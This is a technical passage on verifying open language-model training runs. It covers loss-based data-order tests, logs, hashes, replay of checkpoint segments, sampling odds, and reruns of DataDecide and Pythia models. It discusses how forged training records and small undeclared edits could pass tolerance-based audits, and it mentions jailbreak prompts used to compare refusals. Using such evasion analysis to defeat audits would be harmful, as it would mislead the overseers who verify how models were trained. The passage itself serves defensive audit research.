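Chang and colleagues found a more direct test. A model usually predicts text better just after training on it, so it should have a low loss on the batches that the correct order places just before a checkpoint. They rebuilt the orders for DataDecide's 150-million-weight models and measured each released model's loss on the 50 batches before step 1,250. With the order rebuilt from the model's own seed, the loss was about 0.30 nats lower than with any other order they tried. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.30 nats means that the model gave the correct next token about 35 percent more probability, on a geometric average.

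This test does provide evidence about the publisher's run, because it uses the publisher's weights. It shows that the model had recently been trained on those batches, but not that it was trained on them in exactly that order or on nothing else. Of the three seeds behind the 1B runs that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, only one also has a released 150M run. For that seed, the data order in their 1B rerun had the same hash as the order they had tested. The data orders for the other two seeds remain untested.

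The test is probably weaker late in a run, when each batch changes the weights less. Banaei and colleagues found that, in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, training once on a document lowered its loss by about 0.08 nats per token near the start of the stage but only 0.02 near the end. An auditor could compensate by averaging over more text, which is easy when each batch contains two million tokens.

### What training logs can show

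A training log is a table of measurements that the training program records as it runs. It usually includes the loss, the learning rate and the gradient norm, which is the length of the vector of all the gradients. OLMo 1's program scales the gradients down whenever their norm exceeds 1, so a log of the norm shows how often this happened. Many logs also include the loss on held-out text, which the model does not train on.

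Logs and run names can also reveal restarts. In Ai2's seed-42 mid-training run, the run name changes between the checkpoints at steps 19,000 and 20,000. The two configurations differ only in names and output folder, so this looks like an ordinary restart, but it still makes sense for an auditor to replay the segment between those steps.

A training log is a very coarse check on the weights. Chang and colleagues trained three 1B models from the same starting weights, with the same seed, code and settings, and compared them step by step. The weights differed after step 1, but the logged gradient norm did not differ until steps 4 to 6, and the logged loss until steps 7 to 26, depending on the pair. The log recorded both to four digits. An untrained model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss near 10.8, which would be logged as a value such as 10.83, so differences smaller than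 about 0.01 would be lost in rounding.

Over longer runs, logs can differ by much more, even when nobody has altered them. Chang and colleagues predicted that their rerun of a 150M model would stay within 1 percent of Ai2's logged perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, on eleven collections of held-out text, but the largest difference was 4.7 percent. When they trained a second model from the same seed, the largest difference between their own two models ranged from 2.6 to 15.6 percent at the steps they compared. A rerun that fails to match the publisher's log is therefore not a sign of an undeclared edit.

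A matching log proves little, because different runs on the same data have similar loss curves. After step 10,000, the average held-out losses of three released 1B models with different seeds stayed within 0.0083 of their mean. Two reruns by Chang and colleagues stayed within 0.0110 of that mean. An auditor could easily mistake one run's log for another's by looking at the loss alone.

An auditor can check a log against a checkpoint and the data order without any training. The loss at step 10,001 comes from the weights saved at step 10,000 and the next batch, so the auditor can load that checkpoint, compute the loss on that batch and compare the result with the log. Small rounding differences are normal. When Banaei and colleagues compared two implementations of OLMo 2 in bfloat16, the loss on a document differed by a median of 0.00023 nats per token and a maximum of 0.0029. A larger gap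 over a whole batch would suggest that the checkpoint, batch and log entry do not match. However, the loss is an average over millions of tokens, so a change that affected only a few rare inputs would barely alter it.

A publisher's recorded settings can also be wrong or incomplete. OLMo 2 1B's configuration file sets the strength of the z-loss, a small penalty that stops the model's raw scores from growing too large, to 0.00001. The version of the code that Banaei and colleagues used ignores that setting and applies 0.0001. They couldn't confirm that Ai2 had used the same version, because the configurations in its checkpoints don't record the code version. For the reinforcement-learning stages of post-training, the names of Ai2's experiments include learning rates of 0.0000007 and 0.0000009, while its published commands use 0.0000005. Ai2 hasn't published the logged configurations that could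 show which rate is right.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a publisher posts the hash of a checkpoint, anyone who downloads a copy can check whether its hash matches.

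Banaei and colleagues used hashes to check that their own files had not changed. Before training, they checked all 64 data files against the hashes they had recorded when writing them. Before each of their five launches, they also checked the starting checkpoint, the configuration, the software image and the list of inserted documents. Ai2's log of one post-training stage includes hashes of two tokenizer files, and the researchers' copies matched them. The dataset name in that log now redirects to another name, which shows why a name is less reliable than a hash for identifying data.

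Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not how the publisher made them. Ai2's README describes OLMo 2 1B's final model as the last checkpoint of the seed-42 run, but the main file doesn't match that checkpoint. Everyone who downloads the main file could therefore get the right hash but not the model the README describes.

A digital signature also shows who vouches for a file. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This guards against a third party who swaps the file and posts a new hash beside it. It doesn't help if someone altered the weights before the publisher signed them.

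### When the records became public

A publisher that releases everything at the end of a training run can revise its records at any point during the run. It could correct an old log, replace a checkpoint or choose which of several runs to describe. Much of this may be harmless, but an outsider can't tell what has changed.

Publishing during training limits these revisions. Once a checkpoint for step 50,000 is public, the publisher can't replace it unnoticed after seeing how the model turned out. Stanford's Marin project set out to work this way, running its experiments in public. Ai2's READMEs for OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 link to the training logs but don't give the date each log became public. An auditor who wanted to rely on the logs' timing would need other evidence, such as dated copies or the hosting company's records.

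A developer could get much of the same benefit without releasing its weights early. It would post each checkpoint's hash on the day it saved the checkpoint, in a record it couldn't later change, and release the files after training. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a thousand of them would fit in 32 kilobytes, and they would reveal nothing useful about the weights. The developer could do the same with the seed and the list of data files before training began.

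Early publication still wouldn't prove that a checkpoint was genuine when it was published. If an auditor can replay a segment exactly, the publication date hardly matters, because the replay shows that the declared data and code turn one checkpoint into the next. The date matters more for segments that nobody has replayed, or where a faithful replay doesn't exactly reproduce the next checkpoint.

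## Replaying the training between two checkpoints

Once the checkpoints, optimizer states and data order are in hand, an auditor can test them against one another by replaying a segment.

### The procedure

1. Record the hashes of the checkpoints, data files and code, and compare them with any that the publisher has posted.
2. Load the weights and optimizer state of the earlier checkpoint, along with the step counter, which determines the learning rate.
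3. Rebuild the segment's batches from the published data order.
4. Run the declared training steps on those batches with the declared settings.
5. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the next published checkpoint.
6. Accept the segment if the distance is below the tolerance. Otherwise reject it, and repeat the replay to rule out a mistake before accusing anyone.

The auditor should set the tolerance before step 5, because it is tempting to adjust it after seeing the result.

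A raw distance is hard to judge. The same discrepancy could be trivial near the peak learning rate and serious at the end of a run, when the weights hardly move. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore divide the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment:

e = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [ ½ · ( ‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖ ) ],  with Ŵ_i = R(W_{i−1}, Π_i, c; M)

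Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the published weights at the start and end of segment i, and Ŵ_i is the replayed version of W_i. R is the training program, Π_i the declared sequence of training data, M the settings, and c the rounding noise of the hardware, which varies from one replay to the next. A segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if

Pr_c( e < ε ) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerance (not the constant in Adam's formula) and δ is the share of honest replays that the auditor is willing to reject by mistake. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, more than 99 percent of honest replays must have an error below 0.05.

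Suppose a model with two weights starts a segment at (3, 4), the publisher's next checkpoint is (3, 4.5), and the replay ends at (3, 4.49). The discrepancy is 0.01 and the average movement is 0.495, so e is about 2 percent. The relative L2 distance, which divides by the size of the weights instead, is 0.18 percent. The maximum value of e is 2, reached, for example, if the replayed weights moved but the published ones did not.

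Other researchers divide by other quantities, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) divide only by the replay's movement, which gives the same motionless segment an error of 1.

### From proving ownership to checking a developer

Replaying selected segments began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model's owner save the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of training examples and hashes of those examples, so that they could prove they had trained the model if it were stolen. A thief with only the final weights would not have this record, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking a convincing one would take at least as much computation as training the model.

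They tested the idea on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps. They divided the replay error by the distance between two separately trained models, so an error near 1 means the replay is about as far from the original as an unrelated model is. For ResNet-20, replaying one step at a time gave an error of at most about 0.001, but repeating the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches gave an error of 0.955.

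PyTorch's deterministic mode cut the whole-run error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help ResNet-50. For ResNet-20, saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data (every 390 steps) worked better than deterministic mode. Each replay then starts from the saved weights, so rounding errors from earlier segments cannot build up. Closely spaced checkpoints help an auditor of a language model for the same reason.

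Jia and colleagues also checked that the starting weights looked random, using a statistical test of whether numbers come from a given distribution. At least one layer of ResNet-20 failed the test after seven training steps on average. An auditor who has the random seed can run a stronger check by regenerating the starting weights. Chang and colleagues did this for released DataDecide models and reproduced the step-0 weights exactly. Every other seed they tried matched only the normalization weights, which all start at one.

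*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the method for governments that want to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. The developer would keep a transcript of the settings, the training data in order, and the intermediate checkpoints, including optimizer states where the algorithm uses them. The government would replay parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

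Shavit gives several reasons why a government could not just rerun the entire training run. Developers want to keep their data and weights secret, a full rerun costs as much as the original, and hardware noise makes the two runs diverge. A false transcript might also lead to the same weights. An open release removes the problem of secrecy but not the others.

A developer is also harder to catch than a thief, because it has the true records and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on training. An auditor who suspects the publisher faces Shavit's problem rather than Jia's. Evidence that a false record would be expensive to make is less reassuring when the publisher owns a large cluster.

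### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then looked for tests cheap enough to run on every segment. They used the same tendency that Chang and colleagues later used to check DataDecide's data order: a model predicts text better just after training on it. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

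and look at how much this rises over a segment:

jump(d, i) = memorization(d, W_i) − memorization(d, W_{i−1})

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.00 at both checkpoints, and the loss on d falls from 3.02 to 2.95. Memorization then rises by 0.07, from −0.02 to 0.05. A single example proves little, but the average over many examples shows whether the model was recently trained on them.

The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model had memorized a segment's data most at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. They could test three Pythia models as well, because EleutherAI had published the exact data order, and they found the same pattern. One percent of the data was usually enough to detect it. The pattern faded late in the run for the smallest model, with 70 million weights, but was still clear in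 the last few checkpoints of the 1B model.

An auditor can test the declared order by counting how many of a segment's examples have a jump above the median for all the training data. If the order is wrong, about half should be above it. If 560 of 1,000 are, the order is very probably right, because chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 tries.

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the publisher could have skipped. It uses the cutoff below which 10 percent of held-out examples' jumps fall. If only 2 percent of the segment's examples have jumps below that cutoff, the publisher can have skipped at most about 20 percent of the segment (2/10), assuming that skipped examples behave like held-out ones. This estimate worked well for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but not for the 70M one. For the 1B model, when no data had been skipped, the estimate stayed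 near 5 percent even with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart.

These tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run. They need four sets of losses per segment, each on a sample 1 percent the size of the segment, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text:

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 percent

The memorization tests can only examine text that the publisher has declared. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one GPT-2 segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. Replaying the segment exposed the addition, both with 50 percent more text of the same kind and with 5 percent more text from GitHub. In the 70M Pythia model, a replay could detect an addition of 1/32 of the segment's data. The memorization tests need little compute, but they cannot replace replays. Choi and colleagues warn that even with replays, their protocol could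 miss small additions of data or small direct changes to the weights.

They also propose deriving the seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character would then reshuffle all the data, which would make it much harder to find a second dataset that appears to lead to the same model. OLMo 2 1B's mid-training used seed 42, which does not depend on the data, but 42 is such a common choice that Ai2 is unlikely to have searched for it.

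### Forged records and rounding error

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that false training records have passed some checks that accept results within a tolerance. The question is whether the errors in such records are small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

In data forging, a developer claims that a training step used different examples from the ones it really used. Earlier researchers had argued that the resulting errors could look like ordinary rounding. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated single training steps of four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recorded the largest L2 distance from the original result. They then compared this distance with the errors from existing forging methods.

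In ordinary 32-bit training, the honest error never exceeded about 0.000001. When every example in a batch was false, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in both 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely, honest errors reached about 0.0006, but the forged errors were still about 100 times larger. An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would easily have caught these forgeries.

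The result was less clear when only one example in a batch of 100 was false. In bfloat16, the error was between one and ten times the honest error. This is a weakness when auditing language models, because developers often train them in bfloat16 with much larger batches. Replay with a tolerance can give strong evidence about a whole batch but much weaker evidence about any one document in it.

Suliman and colleagues also found that the right tolerance depends on the hardware. In deterministic mode, one of their image models gave no error when they repeated a step on the same type of GPU, but the error was about 0.000001 between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. An auditor who calibrated the tolerance on a single type of GPU could therefore reject an honest publisher who had used another.

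These experiments covered single steps of small models, so they provide little evidence of how far an honest replay of a large language model drifts over 1,000 steps. Repeated training runs of released models are a better guide.

### Setting the tolerance in advance

More recent proposals measure the honest error before the audit begins. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this for outsourced fine-tuning by repeating the same training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. At the end of a segment, the auditor runs the same batch through the replayed and published weights and compares the gradients instead of the weights. Checking the differences at many percentiles makes a large difference in a small part of the model easier to see.

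Su and colleagues calibrated their limits on the first 100 steps, then rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps, or 0.43 percent. At that rate, an auditor who replayed 100 honest segments would have a 35 percent chance of rejecting at least one, if the errors were independent. Su and colleagues therefore triple the limits before using them. Even with the tripled limits, they rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments from one dataset when they had calibrated the limits on another.

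Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by replaying segments of the auditor's own training run and multiplying the largest error by ten. For an image classifier, this produced tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a replay could miss the published weights by 84 percent of the distance it had moved and still pass. In one test, the trainer had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because the replay error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

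An auditor could replay one segment several times on different GPUs and measure how much the results vary. This variation gives a minimum for the tolerance. An honest publisher's checkpoint may differ from the replay by more than this if the publisher's hardware or software behaved differently from the auditor's.

### How many segments to replay

Replaying every segment is expensive, so most auditors will have to choose a sample. If one of n segments is false and the auditor replays s of them at random, the chance of finding it is

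P = s / n

With 100 replays out of 1,000 segments, the chance is 10 percent. If m segments are false, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(n − m, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all s replays happen to fall on honest segments. For a run with 1,000 segments:

| False segments | 10 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays |
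|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against widespread falsification. If 10 percent of the segments are false, 29 replays give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, as Nguyen and colleagues also calculate. If 1 percent are false, the auditor needs 258 replays. If only one segment is false, as with an undeclared edit made in one place, the auditor needs 950 replays, nearly the whole run.

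The formula holds only if replaying a false segment always exposes it. If the tolerance is so loose that a replay exposes it only half the time, the chance that 100 replays find a single false segment falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

Closer checkpoints do not improve these odds by themselves. If a publisher divides each of the 1,000 segments into ten, a single edit lies in one of 10,000 segments, and the computation needed for 100 of the original replays is enough for 1,000 shorter ones. The chance of finding the edit is still 10 percent. Each replay does become more precise, because rounding errors have less time to grow and an edit of a given size stands out more.

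The publisher must not be able to predict which segments the auditor will choose. Su et al. and Nguyen et al. therefore draw the sample only after the trainer has committed to the records. With a public release, an auditor can post the hashes of all the files, then draw the segments using a public random number that appears later. This also shows others that the auditor did not pick the segments to suit a conclusion.

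Open releases also let anyone take part in the audit. If ten auditors each replay 100 segments at random, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them replays a single false segment (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they divide the 1,000 segments among themselves, they cover the whole run.

The auditor should also check that each segment ends with the weights that start the next, and that the last segment ends with the model people download. Otherwise, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, someone could commit segments from one run and submit a model from another. Comparing hashes is enough if the files are in the same format. OLMo 2 1B's mismatched main file would fail the second check.

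### The cost of a full replay

Replaying every segment takes about as much computation as the original run, because the auditor repeats each step once. It can take much less time, though, because the auditor can start all the segments at once on separate machines, while the original run had to go through the steps in order.

Replaying only a sample of the segments reduces the computation in proportion. If the segments are of equal length, an auditor who repeats 10 percent of the computation has a 10 percent chance of finding a single false segment. For a 7B model, 100 replays would also require downloading up to 9.8 TB of checkpoints. Shavit suggests that developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one. By that standard, looking for one edit with random replays alone takes a lot of computation.

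Much cheaper methods exist if the publisher cooperates after a replay has failed. *Verde* (2025) describes how two parties who disagree about a run can find the step where their results diverge. They compare hashes of their checkpoints, find the first that differs, repeat only the segment before it, and save more closely spaced checkpoints within that segment. They continue until a single step remains. With N checkpoints at each level, each party repeats a fraction of the training equal to

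1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is about 1 percent for N = 100. Because it compares hashes, however, the method needs exact agreement between honest runs.

### Starting with the largest weight changes

Jia and colleagues save computation by replaying only the segments in which the weights moved furthest. They reason that honest training steps are usually small, and that errors in an invented record are easier to detect where the weights jump. The auditor can measure every jump from the published weights alone, without rerunning any training.

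This works well for abrupt breaks. When Choi and colleagues joined the records of two different GPT-2 runs, the weight change at the join stood out, and later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. In their tests of added text, the affected GPT-2 segments had visibly larger weight changes than their neighbours.

Ranking all the segments of a run together would mostly select segments from the same part of training, though, because the learning rate varies. Jia and colleagues partly avoid this by ranking segments separately within each pass through the data, but that helps little with a language model trained on most of its data only once. A missing checkpoint can also make a correctly reported segment look suspicious, because it doubles the segment's length. It therefore makes more sense for an auditor to compare each segment with its neighbours and allow for differences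 in length and learning rate.

Even a careful ranking is far less sensitive than a replay. Suppose an edit is a tenth as long as a segment's normal movement and at right angles to it. The total movement grows by only 0.5 percent (√1.01 ≈ 1.005), which would be hard to notice amid ordinary variation. A replay of the segment would show an error of about 10 percent, plus rounding error.

The publisher can also predict the ranking by calculating it from the same files. Choi and colleagues use weight changes as one of several warning signs, along with sudden jumps in held-out loss and poor results on the memorization tests. They replay every suspicious segment and add some at random. An auditor with enough computation for 100 replays might use 20 on the most suspicious segments and 80 on a random sample of the other 980. If the single false segment shows no warning signs, checking the most suspicious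 segments first lowers the chance of finding it only slightly, from 10 percent to 8.2 percent.

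## Repeating a whole training run from the same seed

A replay usually starts from a checkpoint partway through a run. An auditor could instead start from the step-0 weights, repeat the whole run with the same seed, and compare the finished model with the published one. This needs no saved optimizer states and covers every segment at once. But it takes as much compute as the original training, and rounding differences can grow over the entire run. Researchers who have tried it got models about as good as the originals, but with almost entirely different weights.

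### Rebuilding a DataDecide run

In 2026 Chang and colleagues repeated a 1B DataDecide run twice. They wanted to know whether the same jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request, would work on two models trained from the same seed. The original run trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web text, for 69,369 steps, or 100 billion tokens.

Chang and colleagues used the settings they had rebuilt from Ai2's scripts, changing only file locations, the run name, and the options for remote saving and logging. They kept the released run's starting weights and data order, but could not match the type of GPU or the exact versions of Ai2's software libraries. Each rerun took about four days on eight H200 GPUs, or roughly 745 GPU-hours. Larger models need far more GPU time. The paper cites another group's ten 7B runs, which took about 15,000 hours each on A100s,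 an older type of GPU.

Before starting the 1B runs, they tried the rebuilt settings on a 150M model. This was the rerun whose perplexity missed their 1 percent tolerance, and even at the final step the largest difference was 2.0 percent. They had meant to base the tolerance on how much two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed, but Ai2 had not evaluated any checkpoint twice, so they used 1 percent instead.

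Under their own rule, they then had to stop and look for the cause. They trained the second 150M model to help find it, and its perplexity differed more from the first model's than the first model's had from Ai2's. The weights of their two models differed about as much as those of the first model and Ai2's, with relative L2 distances of 1.12 and 1.15 at step 1,250, compared with 1.41 between models with different seeds.

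Chang and colleagues went ahead with the 1B runs because the starting weights were exact, the data order was exact, and their own two models differed from each other about as much as the models in the failed comparison had. They acknowledge that the last two reasons came from checks they chose after the failure. The decision still seems sensible, because they had set the 1 percent limit without knowing how much correctly repeated runs vary, and two runs with identical settings could not meet it either. But with this much variation, if one of the rebuilt settings had been slightly wrong and had shifted perplexity by 2 percent, the test could not have detected the error.

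### How the weights drift apart

Chang and colleagues used the three short 1B runs whose logged losses stayed identical for at least six steps to find out where the difference begins. Two ran on one machine, and the third ran on another machine with the same type of GPU. After one step, 93 to 96 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed, and the relative L2 distance was 0.0000025. The blocks that still matched held normalization weights from the last layers. By step 100, the distance had grown to 0.019 on the same machine and 0.020 between machines. That is a factor of about 7,600, or a doubling every eight steps on average.

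Using the same machine therefore hardly helped. Chang and colleagues suspect the attention code, which adds up gradients in a varying order, but they did not isolate the cause.

Adam probably makes small differences between runs grow faster early in training, because its first update moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. If rounding makes a gradient 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in the other, the weight moves in opposite directions in the two runs. Its values then differ by about twice the learning rate, which is much larger than the rounding error.

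The table shows the results of the full reruns. Each distance is a percentage of the distance between released models with different seeds at the same step.

| Pair of 1B runs | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 2,500 | Step 69,369 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed, both trained by Chang and colleagues | 0.0000025 | 0.019 to 0.020 | 85% | 1.32 (93.5%) |
| Same seed, rerun and released model | — | — | 85% to 86% | 1.34 (94.4%) |
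| Different seeds, both released | — | — | 100% | 1.42 (100%) |

Most of the separation between a rerun and the released model happens early. At step 2,500, less than 4 percent of the way through training, a rerun was already 86 percent as far from the released model as a model with another seed. The distance rose only slightly over the rest of training. Those first 2,500 steps are also a replay of the start of the released run, since both runs started from the same weights and an empty optimizer.

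The change of hardware and software explains very little of the difference between the reruns and Ai2's model. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet they ended almost as far from each other as from Ai2's model. The first rerun had a cosine similarity of 0.110 with the released model, compared with 0.0004 for models with different seeds. This reflects their common origin, but an auditor with only the final weights would find the two models nearly orthogonal.

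Earlier experiments on image classifiers gave similar results. Chang and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues in which the weights of two GPU runs diverged within 100 steps, with everything except GPU noise held fixed. Also in 2021, Summers and Dinneen removed the GPU noise and changed a single bit of one starting weight. The final models varied in performance about as much as if they had changed any other source of randomness, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes them as vastly different. Jia and colleagues' whole-run error of 0.955 for ResNet-20 is close to the 94.4 percent for DataDecide, even though the two models are very different.

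### Equal quality, different refusals

Distance between weights can exaggerate how different two models are. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Comparing the models' outputs as well therefore makes sense.

On average quality, including the held-out loss in their logs, the reruns were indistinguishable from the originals. For the finished models, Chang and colleagues also calculated

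z = |x − m| / (σ · √(4/3))

where x is the rerun's score, m is the mean of the three released models and σ is the usual variation between seeds. The factor √(4/3) allows for the uncertainty in a mean of only three models. They accepted a rerun if z was at most 2. They applied the same test to two partial reruns, each of which took its starting weights from one released run and its data order from another.

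| Model | Held-out loss | Benchmark average | z for loss | z for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three released models | 2.6551 | 0.5789 | — | — |
| Same seed, first rerun | 2.6489 | 0.5813 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Same seed, second rerun | 2.6522 | 0.5782 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original starting weights, another data order | 2.6543 | 0.5735 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Original data order, other starting weights | 2.6480 | 0.5682 | 0.50 | 1.60 |

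Every model passed, including the two that did not follow the original run's seed. An auditor who used the wrong starting weights or data order would not discover the mistake from these scores.

*UniMaia* (2026), which describes a language model for chess, reports a similar result. Its developers trained with the same settings and seeds on local machines and on university servers. The loss curves had the same large peaks and dips, and the benchmark results were nearly the same. Within each portion of the data, however, the curves differed, probably because the data loader had ordered the examples differently.

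The reruns agreed much less on individual jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training four times, with different post-training seeds, and collected 20 responses from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models. Since 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, they corrected for sampling noise:

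corrected r = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how well its rates on one half of its responses agree with those on the other half, adjusted for the full number of responses. For example, if both models have a reliability of 0.945, a measured correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984.

Models trained from the same seed had a corrected correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained from different seeds. Models built on the same base model had a correlation of 0.985, and the average over all 25 of DataDecide's data mixes was 0.984. Using the same seed therefore raised the correlation less than a fifth of the way from 0.814 to 0.985. Models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order had a correlation of 0.822, no higher than the 0.823 for models in that comparison that shared neither.

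The small advantage of a shared seed did not extend to harmless requests, which a model should answer. On these, the same-seed models agreed slightly less than models with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). Chang and colleagues had only three released models with different seeds to compare against, so differences of a few hundredths could easily depend on which runs they had.

The pattern of a model's refusals can identify the run it came from. Chang and colleagues took two post-trained models from each of 75 DataDecide runs and matched them by their refusals alone. They got all 75 right with the full set of prompts and 98 percent with only 50 prompts. The method could help an auditor check whether a chatbot comes from the base model its publisher names. It works much less well if the safety training changes. When they used different safety data for twelve of the models, they still matched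 every one to its run, but the narrowest margin was only 0.001 in correlation.

### Accidental reruns among the PolyPythias

Three 160M models in *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of additional Pythia runs for studying the effect of the seed, turned out to be unintended same-seed reruns of the original Pythia-160M. The release table describes these models, weight-seed 1 to 3, as varying only in their parameters, so researchers would expect new starting weights and the original data order. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo found that a reset between steps 0 and 1 had given all three the original model's starting weights.

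Experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated data, revealed a problem with the weight-seed models. A "teacher" model learned to favor an animal and then wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers came to favor the same animal. This worked best when teacher and student were copies of the same model. The weight-seed models had the same starting weights and data order as the original, but they passed on preferences much less well than copies would.

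The cause was a leftover gradient. Pythia's first optimizer step has a learning rate of zero, so it does not change the weights, but it does update Adam's running averages. Tang and colleagues inferred that the program had calculated the first gradient from the new random weights, then restored the original weights while keeping the averages. The next update therefore combined a gradient g₁ from the discarded weights with a gradient g₂ from the restored ones. Ignoring Adam's division by √v̂, that update is proportional to

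m̂ = (β₁ · g₁ + g₂) / (1 + β₁)

With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the stray gradient makes up 47 percent of this average. The resulting weight update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original model's, although the same weights and data should have given a value near 1. Tang and colleagues tested their explanation on a group of weights whose gradient they could calculate directly, and their predicted update matched the observed one with a cosine similarity of 0.997 in all three models.

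At common settings, the stray gradient should have faded from the optimizer's averages within about 90 steps. But by step 143,000 the three models were about as far from the original as models trained on the data in a different order. Like the DataDecide reruns, they never returned to the original path, although their initial disturbance was much larger than a rounding error.

The data order labels had a separate problem. The data-seed 1 to 3 models should have the original starting weights and the same data orders as three other models, full-seed 1 to 3. To check this, Tang and colleagues looked for rare tokens that a model had not yet seen. In Pythia, each token has its own row of input weights, and at early checkpoints a row that has not changed belongs to a token that has not appeared. If U_A and U_B are the sets of unseen tokens for two models, their overlap is

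J(U_A, U_B) = |U_A ∩ U_B| / |U_A ∪ U_B|

If model A has not seen tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model B has not seen tokens 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five unseen tokens, so J is 0.4. Models with the same data order should have a J of 1. The method agreed with the actual Pythia data except in one case, where the updates were too small for the published number format to represent.

| 160M models | What the labels suggest | What Tang and colleagues found |
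|---|---|---|
| weight-seed 1 to 3 | new starting weights, original data order | original starting weights and data order, plus a stray gradient |
| data-seed 1 to 3 | original starting weights, data orders of full-seed 1 to 3 | original starting weights, but data orders that match neither the original nor any full-seed model |
| full-seed 1 to 3 | starting weights from seeds 1 to 3 | as labelled |

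An auditor can use this test to compare data orders without training anything, if the publisher has released early checkpoints. The test can reveal a mislabelled run before the auditor spends weeks trying to reproduce it. Comparing file hashes takes even less work, and *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used this method to find identical weights under different checkpoint labels in a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B.

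### Retraining Pythia-160M

The weight-seed models did not have new starting weights, so Tang and colleagues trained their own. They also retrained the original Pythia-160M twice from its own seed, 1234, to make comparisons within the same training environment. Both reruns used the original recipe of 143,000 steps, but on eight A100 GPUs instead of 32 GPUs. One used version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, the training program behind the PolyPythias, and the other used a newer version.

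In version 1.0, the learning rate reached its minimum around step 115,000 and stayed there for the remaining 28,000 steps, while in the newer version it kept falling until the end. Summed over all training steps, the learning rate was therefore about 6 percent higher in the newer run, even though both runs had the same nominal settings.

Tang and colleagues discovered this from the vocabulary table's padding rows, which receive no gradient from the data, so only weight decay changes them. After T steps, the length of such a row is

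‖w_T‖ = ‖w_0‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ ‖w_0‖ · e^(−λS)

where S is the sum of all the learning rates. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a row ends at 62 percent of its original length. S is then −ln(0.62)/0.01, or about 48. If S were 6 percent higher, the row would end at about 60 percent. A difference of that size is easy to measure, because random variation between runs does not affect these rows.

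Auditors can use this to check a declared learning-rate schedule by computing S for each segment from two published checkpoints and comparing it with the declared values. The method requires a model with padding rows and a known rate of weight decay, and it cannot detect a change that leaves the sum the same. A repeat of the DataDecide settings would still need this check, because it can find an error that the loss curve might hide.

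The version 1.0 rerun came closer to the original. Its ability to pass a preference to a copy of itself developed across checkpoints much as the original's had, while the same ability improved far less in the newer version. The learning rate is a likely explanation, but each version was run only once, so chance could also have played a part.

Even the closer rerun, which matched the original in how it developed, was not interchangeable with it. Preferences passed between the two only about as well as between models with the same starting weights and different data orders. In Tang and colleagues' main experiments, when teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students favored the animal more than any control student did. When the two shared only their starting weights, the figure was 47 percent.

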